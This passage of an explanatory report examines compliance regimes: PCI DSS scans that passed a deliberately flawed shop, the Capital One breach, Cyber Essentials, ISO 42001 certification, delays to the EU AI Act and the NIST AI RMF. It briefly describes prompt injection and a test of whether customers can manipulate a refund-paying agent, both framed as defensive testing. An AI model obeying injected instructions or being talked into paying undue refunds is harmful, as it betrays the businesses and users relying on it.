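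The researchers also had trouble reporting their findings. They tried to contact the Internal Revenue Service nine times in three months and got only automatic replies. The organisations that keep public lists of software flaws rejected their reports because a standard is not software. The PCI Council's working group for version 4.0 took up some of the findings after a member organisation passed them on. A standards body with no channel for such reports will be slower to realise that it needs new text.

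### Shops that should have failed

Small online merchants mostly assess themselves, but every quarter a scanning company also probes their website from outside for known weaknesses. Rahaman and colleagues tested these scans by building an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect. They signed the shop up with six scanning services, four of which the PCI Council had approved. After each scan, the researchers fixed only what the service insisted on and requested another, until the shop passed.

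All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The best service found 21 of the 29 flaws and let the shop pass with seven remaining. The worst, which was not on the Council's approved list, let it pass with 25. None of them detected that the shop sent login details over an unencrypted connection. All six detected that its database accepted connections from anywhere on the internet, which is a reason to fail under the Council's guide for scanning companies, but four passed it anyway.

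The researchers suggest an economic explanation. A strict scanning company may lose customers, because a merchant who keeps failing its scans can move to a more lenient one. They are fairly optimistic that this can be fixed, because the Council approves scanning companies and can remove those that do poor work.

They also ran 17 unobtrusive checks on 1,203 real shops and found that 1,031 (86%) had at least one flaw that should have made them fail their scans. The researchers assumed that most of these shops had passed, since banks require it, but some banks may not have looked at the reports.

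The 86% also depends heavily on one check. On 760 sites, the page loaded scripts from elsewhere without verifying that nobody had tampered with them. PCI DSS had no explicit rule against this until version 4.0, so a scanning company could reasonably have passed those sites, and part of the result may reflect the rule's late arrival after all. But 520 shops, or 43%, had at least two flaws that should have made them fail, so at least that many would fail even without the check on scripts.

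Most of the other flaws had nothing to do with new technology. PCI DSS already required merchants to encrypt sensitive data in transit and to protect their databases from the internet. The scanning companies either missed the violations or excused them, and a more modern catalogue would not have changed that.

Even a perfect scanner would leave a lot unchecked, because the longest questionnaire for merchants has 340 questions and the researchers judged that a scan could verify the answers to only 31. On-site audits, which mainly cover large merchants, may be more reliable, but the study did not test them. Mahmud, Acharya and colleagues noted in *Cardpliance* that earlier research had largely overlooked phone apps that ask for card numbers, although PCI DSS applies to them too.

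### Capital One

Capital One, a large American bank, was one of the first banks to move its systems to the cloud. It had eight data centres in 2014 and closed them all by early 2021. In March 2019 an outsider copied nearly 30 gigabytes of data from credit card applications out of the bank's storage on AWS, affecting about 106 million people in the United States and Canada. The bank found out in July, when a stranger emailed to say that its data was on a public website.

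Neto, Madnick and colleagues reconstructed the breach from court records and technical reports in *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*. A misconfigured firewall in front of one of the bank's web applications passed on commands that it should have blocked. The intruder used those commands to obtain temporary login credentials with far more access than the firewall needed, covering more than 700 storage folders. The bank's logs recorded the intruder copying data, but nobody acted on this at the time. Encryption did not help much, because the same access allowed the intruder to decrypt data. AWS said its own systems had not been compromised, which fits the usual division of work between provider and customer.

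The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), found in its *Consent Order* (2020) that the bank "failed to establish effective risk assessment processes" before it moved to the cloud in or around 2015. The bank also lacked adequate controls on network security and data loss, and did not deal effectively with alerts. Its internal auditors missed many weaknesses and did not report others clearly to the board's audit committee. When they did raise concerns, the board sometimes failed to hold managers to account.

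The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings, and the order does not say that the deficiencies caused the breach. The OCC (2020) fined the bank $80 million, citing its poor risk assessment and its failure to correct the deficiencies in time.

The bank had described its preparations very differently. In 2018 one of its executives said in an AWS case study that, before moving "a single workload", staff from across the company had built a risk framework for the cloud that was as strict as the one for its own data centres. Both accounts could be partly true, since a framework can exist without being effective, but a customer reading the case study would have had no way to tell whether this one was effective.

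Neto and colleagues do not name any certificate or SOC 2 report, so it is unclear what outside assurance covered the systems involved. They infer that the bank used NIST's Cybersecurity Framework partly from job advertisements that asked for experience with it. We therefore can't tell from this case whether an external auditor overlooked the problem.

The Capital One breach is not good evidence that slow updates to the frameworks caused harm. PCI DSS and ISO 27001 did not yet name the cloud in their requirements, but NIST's framework already called for companies to limit access rights to what people and systems need, and to monitor for unauthorised activity. Neto and colleagues conclude that NIST's recommendations would probably have been enough if the bank had applied them properly.

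That conclusion benefits from hindsight. The researchers divided the attack into seven stages and found 61 places where an item in the framework could have helped. One item, on monitoring for unauthorised people, connections, devices and software, fits all seven stages. Items this broad would fit almost any breach, so the match doesn't prove that someone working through the framework in 2018 would have found the faulty firewall. The same caution applies to newer catalogues. Under ISO's later cloud control, an organisation should have a process for using cloud services securely, and the bank believed it had one.

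The evidence points mainly to controls that the bank knew about but implemented poorly. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Neto and colleagues, reported that the bank bought attack-detection software in late 2017 and had not finished installing it more than a year later. Adding text to a catalogue does little to help a company that is already failing to act on its own auditors' warnings.

The OCC's order mostly addressed how the bank made decisions. The bank had to give its examiner a comprehensive risk assessment before any major technology change and review whether its internal auditors had the right expertise. The order also required better control over how the bank configured its containers, two years before the PCI Council published its supplement on containers. American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach* reports that the OCC later lifted the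 order.

### Whether basic controls reduce incidents

If most harm comes from neglecting familiar controls, a short list that companies follow may matter more than an up-to-date one. Britain has tried a short list since 2014 with Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that covers only firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access rights and malware protection. According to the government department DSIT, companies can get the basic certificate through a self-assessment that someone else verifies, or the "Plus" version, which adds independent testing.

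The most striking evidence for the scheme comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which says that certified organisations are 92% less likely to claim on cyber insurance. The minister for cyber security cited this figure in 2024 and concluded that the scheme was working. The government published an independent evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), on the same day.

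Careful companies may be more likely to get certified. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible, so the certified group is unlikely to be typical.

A 92% reduction means that if 100 in every 10,000 uncertified companies made a claim, only eight in every 10,000 certified ones would. Suppose the certified companies were so careful that they would have claimed half as often anyway. Certification would still have cut their claims by 84%, from 50 to eight. To explain the whole difference, carefulness alone would have to make companies more than 12 times less likely to claim, which seems too large an effect.

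However, the 92% figure is based on insurance claims rather than attacks, and it comes from the provider of the free insurance bundled with the certificate. Some companies may forget they have this cover and never claim, whereas a company that pays for a policy is likely to remember it. Company size also matters, because larger companies have more to lose and more systems to attack. The figure is encouraging, but it is not a reliable measure of how many breaches the controls prevent.

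The figure also doesn't directly show whether a catalogue needs to keep up with technology. Cyber Essentials brought all cloud services into its scope only in January 2022, the same year that PCI DSS and ISO 27001 added the cloud to their requirements. The scheme's supporters can fairly argue that the same few controls keep coming up. Capital One's breach began with wrong settings and excessive access rights, and many of the flaws in the shops that Rahaman and colleagues checked were wrong settings or out-of-date software.

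But applying a basic control to a new technology still takes specific knowledge. An administrator who carefully limits what each employee can open on an office server may not realise that a cloud firewall can have access rights of its own. A general rule to limit access rights covers the firewall, but the administrator needs technical guidance to find and change its settings.

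## ISO 42001 and the European AI standards

ISO took 16 years to write a control on cloud computing, but it published a standard on AI little more than a year after the release of ChatGPT. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), better known as ISO 42001, came out on 18 December 2023. ISO already had a full draft when ChatGPT was released, which partly explains the speed, and the final text still describes an older kind of AI. The European Union needed a different sort of standard to support its AI Act, and the wait for it has delayed the law itself.

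### The AI management system

ISO 42001 has the same structure as ISO 27001, with requirements in clauses 4 to 10 and a list of controls in Annex A. India has adopted it word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The standard applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, so a company that trains language models and a shop that rents a chatbot can both be certified against it.

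The organisation first identifies its AI systems, their purposes and its own role, and then sets the scope. Senior managers write an AI policy, set objectives and assign responsibilities. The organisation then carries out two assessments, which are easy to confuse.

The risk assessment starts from the organisation's own objectives. The organisation identifies what could help or hinder them, estimates the likelihood and the consequences for itself, individuals and society, and compares the result with its own criteria. The impact assessment starts from the people affected, and covers what could happen to them and to society if the organisation uses the system as intended or if someone misuses it in a foreseeable way. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans might list unpaid loans and fines in its risk assessment. In its impact assessment, it would consider the applicants whom the system wrongly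 refuses, and whether the system refuses some groups more often than others. The bank must then consider those findings in its risk assessment.

ISO publishes separate guidance on AI risk management (ISO 23894), which adapts its general advice on managing risk, and on AI impact assessments (ISO 42005).

The organisation next chooses its controls, compares them with Annex A and records the result in a Statement of Applicability, as under ISO 27001. Annex A has 38 controls under nine headings, including data, the life cycle of an AI system, information for users, and suppliers. Management must approve the plan for dealing with the risks and accept any remaining risk.

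ISO 27001 leaves advice on each control to a companion standard, while ISO 42001 includes its own in Annex B. Organisations must consider this advice, but they don't have to follow it or explain why they haven't.

Once the system is running, the organisation repeats both assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are due, and carries out internal audits. The certification body's first audit has two stages. Its auditors review the organisation's documented processes and decide what evidence they need, then return to check whether the organisation follows those processes. Surveillance audits and recertification then follow the same cycle as for ISO 27001.

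Twenty-five of the 38 controls in ISO 42001 require the organisation to document something, and none sets a numerical limit on an AI system's performance.

### Control 6.2.4, from wording to evidence

Control 6.2.4 is about testing. Engineers usually distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it suits its purpose. The control's single binding sentence requires the organisation to define and document its measures for both, and to specify criteria for using them.

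Suppose the shop from the earlier examples puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about returns. The chatbot is built on a language model rented from an AI company, and it occasionally confidently describes a refund policy that the shop doesn't have. Such inventions are called hallucinations.

Annex B advises the shop to document how it will test the chatbot, how closely the test data resemble real use, what error rate it can accept, and what a version must achieve before release. The shop might take 500 questions from old customer emails, have staff compare the chatbot's answers with the written policy, and allow at most ten wrong answers, or 2%.

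An auditor would want to see the test plan, the questions, the reasoning behind the 2%, the dated results and the manager's approval. The shop would get a finding if it had no criteria. It would also struggle to pass with a test plan and no test results, even though control 6.2.4, read strictly, requires only that it define its tests. The sentence about evaluating the system against the criteria is in the guidance, but the shop must put its chosen controls into practice, and control 6.2.5 requires it to make sure appropriate requirements are met before deployment.

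A competitor could also pass while allowing 10% of answers to be wrong. If each chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month, the shop has accepted up to 200 wrong answers and its competitor up to 1,000. The auditor could challenge a careless choice by asking whether 10% fits the competitor's own risk criteria and impact assessment, but ISO provides no figure to compare it with.

The company also chooses how many questions the test has. One wrong answer in 50 and ten in 500 are both an error rate of 2%. With 50 questions, though, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), while with 500 it is probably below 4%.

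ISO's advice on monitoring does include an example of a metric, the F1 score, which combines two kinds of mistake:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

Here *TP* is the number of cases the system correctly flags, *FP* the number it flags wrongly, and *FN* the number it misses. If a fraud detector flags 100 payments, of which 80 are fraudulent, and misses another 20 frauds, its score is 160/200, or 0.8, and the company decides whether that is good enough.

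The metric works well for a system that sorts payments into two groups. It is less helpful to the shop, because most of the work is deciding whether each of the chatbot's answers is right, and someone has to do that before the metric can be used.

### A draft from before ChatGPT

The dates help explain the choice of example. BSI published the draft for comment on 14 November 2022, 16 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Comments were due by 2 January 2023, according to a notice on the AI Standards Hub. Publication was due that August, according to the law firm CMS's *Managing AI*, but ISO did not open the final vote until 6 October. The committee therefore had about nine months after the consultation to respond to the new technology.

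The published standard does not mention generative models, language models or AI agents. It comes closest when it gives deepfakes as an example of misinformation and suggests telling users that AI created an image. The tasks it lists for measuring performance are classification, regression, ranking, clustering and dimensionality reduction, which all involve sorting data or making predictions from it. The attacks it lists are corrupting the training data, stealing a model, and recovering training data from a model. It omits prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. For a company that uses agents, the most relevant passages are a short note that the level of automation can affect safety and advice on human reviewers who can override the system's decisions.

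ISO 42001 includes the two additions on climate change that ISO's management board approved in September 2023, three months before publication. So there was time that autumn to add a short sentence on a new subject. But the board had supplied the climate wording, whereas the committee would have had to agree on its own sentence about language models.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a July report on insuring AI agents, compares how four standards and frameworks deal with hallucinations. It finds that neither ISO 42001 nor ISO 23894 mentions hallucinations, and that control 6.2.4 is the closest match. NIST's guidance on generative AI does name them as a risk. The report discloses that Trout and two co-authors work for the company behind AIUC-1, a rival standard. This conflict of interest matters little here, since anyone can search the standards for the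 word.

Annex B of ISO 42001 has about a page of guidance on control 6.2.4, so it is too harsh to say that the control offers no further guidance. But nothing on that page would prompt a company to test whether its language model invents answers. The company would have to think of that itself, just as cloud customers had to identify their own risks under the 2013 edition of ISO 27001. Companies that assess their risks well will include such a test. Others can be certified with a test plan that covers only response times and spelling, unless the auditor knows what language models get wrong.

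### Certificates before rules for certifiers

At first, it was largely up to the certification bodies to ensure that auditors knew this. ISO 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, was still a draft in October 2024, and ISO (2025) published it the following year. By then several well-known companies already had certificates. AWS announced one in November 2024, and the AI developer Anthropic followed in January 2025.

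ISO 17021-1, which applies to anyone who certifies management systems, already required certifiers to define what their auditors must know for each type of system. It did not specify what an auditor of AI should know, so each certifier had to work that out and persuade its accreditation body that the answer was adequate. The accreditation bodies were new to the subject too. Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* describes Schellman as the first firm accredited for ISO 42001 by ANAB, an American accreditation body.

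The new requirements appear in the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that NABCB, India's accreditation board, uses to assess certifiers. Each auditor must have at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, at least a year's experience with AI, 24 hours of training, and recent experience of auditing management systems.

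One year of experience with AI is little for someone who must judge how a leading developer tests its models. However, the audit team as a whole must have the skills to cover the technology in scope, and it can bring in technical experts. The team must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the management system.

The rules for team leaders show how new the field is. A leader should have learned under someone who has done at least three ISO 42001 audits, but few such people existed when ISO wrote the rule. For up to two years after the year of publication, possibly until the end of 2027, three ISO 27001 audits count instead. Until then, someone whose experience is mostly in information security can lead an AI audit. That person will know how to examine access rights and backups but may never have looked closely at a test of a language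 model.

ISO 42006 also requires the certifier to ask, before the audit, whether the client will withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides that it can't do a proper audit without the material, the audit can't go ahead until the client provides access. But because ISO 42001 is about management, a certifier could reasonably decide that test records and interviews are enough, and never use the model.

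### What a certificate covers

Schellman issued an ISO 42001 certificate to Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. Anthropic's announcement of 13 January 2025 describes the certificate as being for "our AI management system" (Anthropic, 2025). It lists testing and monitoring "to verify systems behave as intended" as one element of the system, but doesn't name a model or give a test result.

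To find the exact scope of Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate, a customer needs the certificate itself, which Anthropic makes available through its online trust centre. Anthropic lists ISO 42001 on a help page about its commercial products, which suggests that the certificate is relevant to them but doesn't define what it covers. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the standard and a date in October 2025, but no scope.

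The ISO 42001 certificate that the certification body A-LIGN (2025) issued to Automation Anywhere, a software company, covers all the AI-based automation products that the company delivers to its customers. Its scope includes products based on AI agents and refers to language models obtained through Microsoft, Google and Amazon. So a certificate can name language models and agents even though the standard doesn't. This certificate means that Automation Anywhere has a system for managing its use of those models, not that A-LIGN has tested them.

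AWS's certificate names the four services it covers, so customers can check whether the one they use is included. One of the four, Amazon Bedrock, gives customers access to models from several developers, but a customer choosing between two of those models can't tell from the certificate which is safer. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings, but that result is about AWS's management rather than the models.

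ISO 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A developer may advertise its own certification but may not present a model as certified. The certificate must also identify the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on, so a customer can request that version to check whether the company included control 6.2.4.

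A developer may release many models before its certificate expires. The company must tell its certifier about matters that could affect the management system, such as a change of ownership, a different scope or major changes to its processes. A new model developed in the usual way isn't on that list. Auditors may examine how the company tested the model if they select it during a surveillance audit, but customers could have been using it for months by then.

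### The AI Act and presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, does regulate individual systems. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) explains that most of the Act's detailed requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include stand-alone systems for purposes such as recruitment or assessing creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in products the EU already regulates. Among other things, the provider must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and ensure that the system is accurate, robust and secure. The system must then go through a conformity assessment.

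The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. As with toys and machinery, the EU leaves such details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it get a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume a system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

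Using the standards is voluntary. A company can comply in another way, but it has to show that its method is good enough, and it can't be sure a regulator will agree. For certain biometric systems, following the standards also lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself instead of going to an outside body.

ISO 42001 doesn't provide this presumption, though a company might think it does because the text has been approved as a European Standard. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, approved it on 13 March 2026, and the national bodies of 34 countries had until September to adopt it. But a European Standard becomes a harmonised standard only if the Commission requests it and lists it. Standards written for an EU law normally have an annex that matches their clauses to the law's requirements. CEN adopted ISO 42001 without modification and added no such annex. The European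 version's foreword mentions no request from the Commission.

Another difference, as Dhiman points out, is that ISO 42001 governs an organisation's processes, whereas the Act governs systems placed on the market. Under ISO 42001, the organisation assesses risks to its own objectives and sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. The Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever the organisation's objectives are. A well-run organisation could therefore pass an ISO 42001 audit with no faults found and still sell a recruitment system that breaches the Act.

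Certification can still save work. Dhiman suggests that companies keep a single set of controls and evidence for both purposes, since records of tests, data and incidents are useful for either. In the United States, Colorado's original AI law recognised ISO 42001, along with NIST's framework, as a basis for a defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

### Late standards and a later law

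CEN and its counterpart for electrical technology, CENELEC, have a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which initially expected to make considerable use of ISO's work. CYS's *The Role of International Standards in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2022), a set of slides from the Cypriot standards body, describes JTC 21 as "about to adopt" several ISO standards, including ISO 42001, which ISO had not yet published. It adds that the committees were still discussing how ISO's work could help with the AI Act. The adoption took more than three years, and JTC 21 decided to write a separate standard on quality management for the Act.

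In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. The subjects were:

- risk management
- data quality and governance
- record-keeping through logs
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

JTC 21 missed the deadline. Its draft on quality management was the first of the main standards to reach public consultation, on 30 October 2025, six months after the whole set was due. That month, CEN and CENELEC announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Under these measures, a draft that national bodies approved at the consultation stage would go straight to publication without the usual final vote.

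JTC 21 had a harder task than the committees behind the cloud standards. By 2022, companies had more than a decade of experience dividing security work between cloud providers and customers, and ISO could draw on it. Nobody had comparable experience specifying how accurate a system that sorts job applicants should be, or turning a fundamental right into something an engineer can test.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, which was too soon even under the new timetable. The Act allows the Commission to write its own specifications if standards are late, but on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties until it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, subject to a final date. On 7 May 2026, negotiators for the EU institutions agreed on fixed dates instead. According to Dhiman, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for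 stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of one year.

The same agreement added a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented, with effect from 2 December 2026. The ban could take effect within seven months because companies needed only time to react, not a technical standard. A duty to be appropriately accurate is hard to enforce until somebody has decided how to measure accuracy.

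When the PCI Council was slow to write about containers, merchants still had to follow the existing rules. The late AI standards have had a more serious effect, because people whom a high-risk system treats unfairly must wait longer for the Act's protection. The PCI Council also ruled out in advance any change to its dates for version 4.0, and it kept to them. Companies that had started preparing for August 2026 have learned that an EU deadline can move, so they may be slower to prepare for the next one.

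Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems therefore have until December 2027. A finished JTC 21 standard can help them prepare before then, but it gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission lists it in the Official Journal. A sales brochure that describes ISO 42001 as the route to AI Act compliance is wrong.

### Whether certifying a process is enough

ISO had good reasons for writing a standard about management. Trout and colleagues note that AI capabilities change significantly every few months, so a detailed standard needs constant revision, while an abstract one gives users and auditors little guidance. They see the strengths of the ISO family as flexibility, broad applicability and little need for revision. They expect ISO to revise ISO 42001 about every five years, which would put the next edition around 2028.

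Control 6.2.4 shows that general wording can remain applicable as technology changes. It covers both a fraud detector from 2015 and the shop's chatbot, and it would still apply if the shop replaced the chatbot with an agent that can pay refunds itself. The shop would then have to repeat its risk and impact assessments, and it should add tests, such as whether a customer can persuade the agent to pay a refund that isn't due. If ISO had set a precise limit on chatbot errors in 2023, the limit would have missed this risk, much as the PCI rule on servers did not account for virtual machines.

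Auditing management also makes sense, since an ISO 42001 auditor would ask about the kind of weaknesses the American bank regulator found at Capital One.

The usual criticism is that a certificate for a process provides no information about results. Trout and colleagues compare testing whether a car can stop within a given distance with checking whether it has brakes. ISO 42001 is a further step removed, closer to checking whether the manufacturer has a documented procedure for testing brakes. A company with an excellent procedure will usually make better cars, but nobody has shown how strongly an ISO 42001 certificate predicts an AI system's behaviour.

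For customers, the critics have the stronger argument. ISO 42001 ages slowly partly because it commits certified companies to few things an outsider could check. The shop and its competitor have the same certificate, though one accepts five times as many wrong answers as the other. A standard can avoid this by making certification depend on test results, as AIUC-1 does, but then someone has to keep the tests up to date. ISO is drafting ISO 42007, a high-level framework for setting up schemes that certify AI systems themselves. Whoever runs such a scheme will still have to choose the tests and the pass marks.

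A certificate can still help a customer who is willing to ask questions. If the shop's Statement of Applicability includes control 6.2.4, the shop should have a test plan, an error limit and a dated set of results. ISO doesn't require the shop to publish these, although Annex B lists accuracy and performance among the things a company can tell its users. A business considering the same chatbot can ask for the results, and has reason to be suspicious if a certified supplier can't produce them.

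## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), or AI RMF, is the best-known American guide to managing AI risks. A 2020 law required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write it. The framework is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector. It has no certificate, and NIST doesn't inspect the organisations that use it or accredit anyone else to do so. A company can therefore tell customers it follows the framework without having been inspected.

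### Four functions

The main part of the framework, the Core, has four functions. Suppose the shop with the returns chatbot adopts the framework. Under Govern, the shop decides who is responsible for the chatbot and how much risk it will tolerate. Under Map, it works out what the chatbot is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests for those problems. Under Manage, it acts on the results, perhaps by fixing the chatbot or switching it off. Govern applies to the whole organisation, while the shop can apply the other three to each AI system separately.

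The functions divide into categories, and the categories into subcategories that each describe an outcome in a sentence or two. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) lists 72 of these outcomes. NIST also publishes a playbook with suggested actions, questions to document and further reading for each outcome. NIST says the playbook is not a checklist, so readers can use whichever parts they find useful.

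Under subcategory Measure 2.3, an organisation should measure how well its system performs, demonstrate this under conditions similar to those in which people will use it, and document the measures. The shop already has a test from its work on ISO 42001, with 500 questions from old customer emails and a limit of ten wrong answers. But people may ask different things in a chat window, especially if the website already answers the simple questions.

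Suppose 400 of the test questions were simple and 100 were about awkward cases, such as gifts and sale items. The chatbot got four of the simple ones wrong (1%) and six of the awkward ones (6%), so it passed with exactly ten mistakes, or 2%. If awkward cases make up half of the real questions, the expected error rate is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 6% = 3.5%

With 10,000 questions a month, customers would get about 350 wrong answers, not the 200 that the test suggested.

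Measure 2.3 gives the shop a reason to look for this problem. ISO makes a similar point about test data, but only in its guidance. The shop still has to work out nearly everything else for itself. It has to collect realistic conversations, decide what counts as a wrong answer, find someone to grade the answers, set a limit and choose when to repeat the test. NIST deliberately lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance.

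Under another subcategory, Measure 1.1, an organisation should document the risks it will not or cannot measure. A customer could learn a lot from that list, though NIST doesn't expect anyone to publish it.

### A core that stays put

NIST asked the public for information in July 2021, then published a concept paper in December and two later drafts, and held a series of workshops (NIST, 2021). More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to the resource centre's overview, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The workshop on the second draft was in October 2022, about six weeks before ChatGPT was released, and version 1.0 came out on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after the release. NIST had therefore settled most of the text before language models became widely used.

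NIST addressed generative AI by writing a profile, which applies the Core's functions and subcategories to a particular setting or technology. The profile came out on 26 July 2024, according to NIST's main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST could have revised the Core instead. Version 1.0 has a numbering plan for revisions, under which a minor one would be 1.1 and a major one would change the first digit.

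The profile describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, such as "confabulation" (NIST's term for hallucination) and information security, which includes prompt injection. NIST suggests more than 200 actions and files each under an existing subcategory. Under Measure 2.3, for example, it advises checking claims about a model's capabilities with well-tested methods and sharing test results with whoever approves the release. Under Measure 2.5, which covers whether a system is valid and reliable, it advises against judging a model from a few anecdotes and recommends checking the sources the model cites. This would prompt the shop to test for invented refund policies, which nothing in ISO 42001 does, but the shop would still have to decide how many are acceptable.

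A company that had organised its work around the 2023 Core could add these actions without renumbering anything. The PCI Council's supplements work in much the same way, except that they accompany a binding standard. NIST's framework is voluntary, so new material has no less force in a profile than it would in the Core, and NIST can leave the Core unchanged for longer.

The profile also came out fairly quickly, 20 months after ChatGPT, while the PCI Council's first dedicated documents took 78 months for the cloud and 114 for containers. ChatGPT spread much faster than either, so NIST had less excuse to wait. NIST also had a deadline, because in October 2023 President Biden ordered a generative AI companion to the framework within 270 days. It published the profile on the last day. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the profile remained available.

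### The revision and what is driving it

NIST has said since at least June 2026 that it is revising version 1.0. In August the resource centre still described the new version as "in progress", and no draft had appeared by early December, so organisations are still working from the 2023 text. Saxton's November 2026 comparison, which matches the 72 subcategories to another set of AI controls, uses version 1.0.

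#### Agents and critical infrastructure

NIST has so far responded to technical change by publishing new documents around the Core. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) give examples of AI systems that operators might use, including agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own. They want such agents to have tested and verified guardrails. Operators also need systems that fail safely, lose performance gradually, and work with old equipment spread over many sites.

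NIST's *Concept Note* announces an infrastructure profile but does not yet recommend any controls. NIST invited operators and suppliers to join a mailing list and a planned Slack channel to discuss the profile. Version 1.0 of the framework took 13 months from concept paper to publication. At that pace, the profile would come out around May 2027.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026), covers agents in more depth. It classifies attacks on AI and the defences against them, building on an earlier NIST series. The new edition concentrates on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them, according to the NIST (2026) bulletin that announced it on 9 November. Comments are due by 18 December. The draft isn't part of the AI RMF, but NIST intends it to inform other standards and guides.

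#### Three subjects to remove

The political changes began on 23 July 2025, when the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. More than a year later, in August 2026, the copy of version 1.0 on NIST's website still had its original wording, under a notice about the instruction.

If NIST carries out the instruction, Govern 3 is the clearest target, because it has organisations prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when managing AI risks. Measure 2.12 is a less clear case, since it covers the environmental impact of training and running AI models but doesn't use the words "climate change". Misinformation is a bigger subject in the generative AI profile than in the framework, and the profile lists "information integrity" as one of its 12 risks. The instruction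 names only the framework, so NIST could leave that risk in the profile or decide that the two documents should match.

Deleting a few passages shouldn't take 16 months, so NIST may be making a broader revision or may have had more urgent work. The Action Plan also prompted other work at NIST, including a May 2026 workshop on handling AI incidents that more than 400 people attended. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating the agency's cybersecurity incident guidelines among the next steps. Politicians can therefore remove subjects from technical work, but they can also speed it up, as Biden's deadline for the profile had already shown.

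#### From AI to SI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order applies only to new documents. Version 1.0 of the framework therefore keeps its name and wording. By the next day, NIST's topic page on AI was titled *Super intelligence*, though its menu still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework".

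The new term, "Super Intelligence", covers the same technology as "artificial intelligence". The National Institutes of Health's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) copies the legal definition of AI and replaces "artificial" with "[Super]". Under this definition, the shop's chatbot is a Super Intelligence system, and so is a simple program that predicts how many parcels will come back next week.

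Even so, the change can cause practical trouble. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026), written for a privacy professionals' association, calls it a terminology challenge for companies' governance programmes. A compliance officer who searches NIST's new drafts for "AI system" may miss the relevant passages. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that federal agencies use both terms, sometimes on the same page, and that California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying AI. The November draft on attacks has both new material on agents and new vocabulary, so a reader comparing it with the previous edition has to work out which differences matter.

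### How voluntary text comes to bind

NIST can't require a company to use the framework, but others can give it legal force, most simply through a contract. If a hospital buys a chatbot and the supplier promises to follow the AI RMF, the supplier risks a claim for breach of contract if it doesn't. A general promise is hard to enforce, though, because the framework has 72 outcomes and no pass mark. The hospital would do better to name a specific outcome in the contract, such as Measure 2.3, and ask for the test results.

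The federal government could use its buying power in a similar way. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the Action Plan gave its instruction on the framework and then recommended updating federal procurement guidelines.

State laws can also reward companies for following the framework. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as intentional unlawful discrimination. As enacted, a company that finds a violation through internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the generative AI profile, which is voluntary, or another recognised framework.

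The Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so if NIST publishes a new one, the test for the defence changes without a vote in Texas. That keeps the law current, but it also means a White House instruction to NIST could change what a company must do to defend itself in a Texas court. NIST might also put "Super Intelligence" in the new version's title, and lawyers would then have to argue that it is still the same document.

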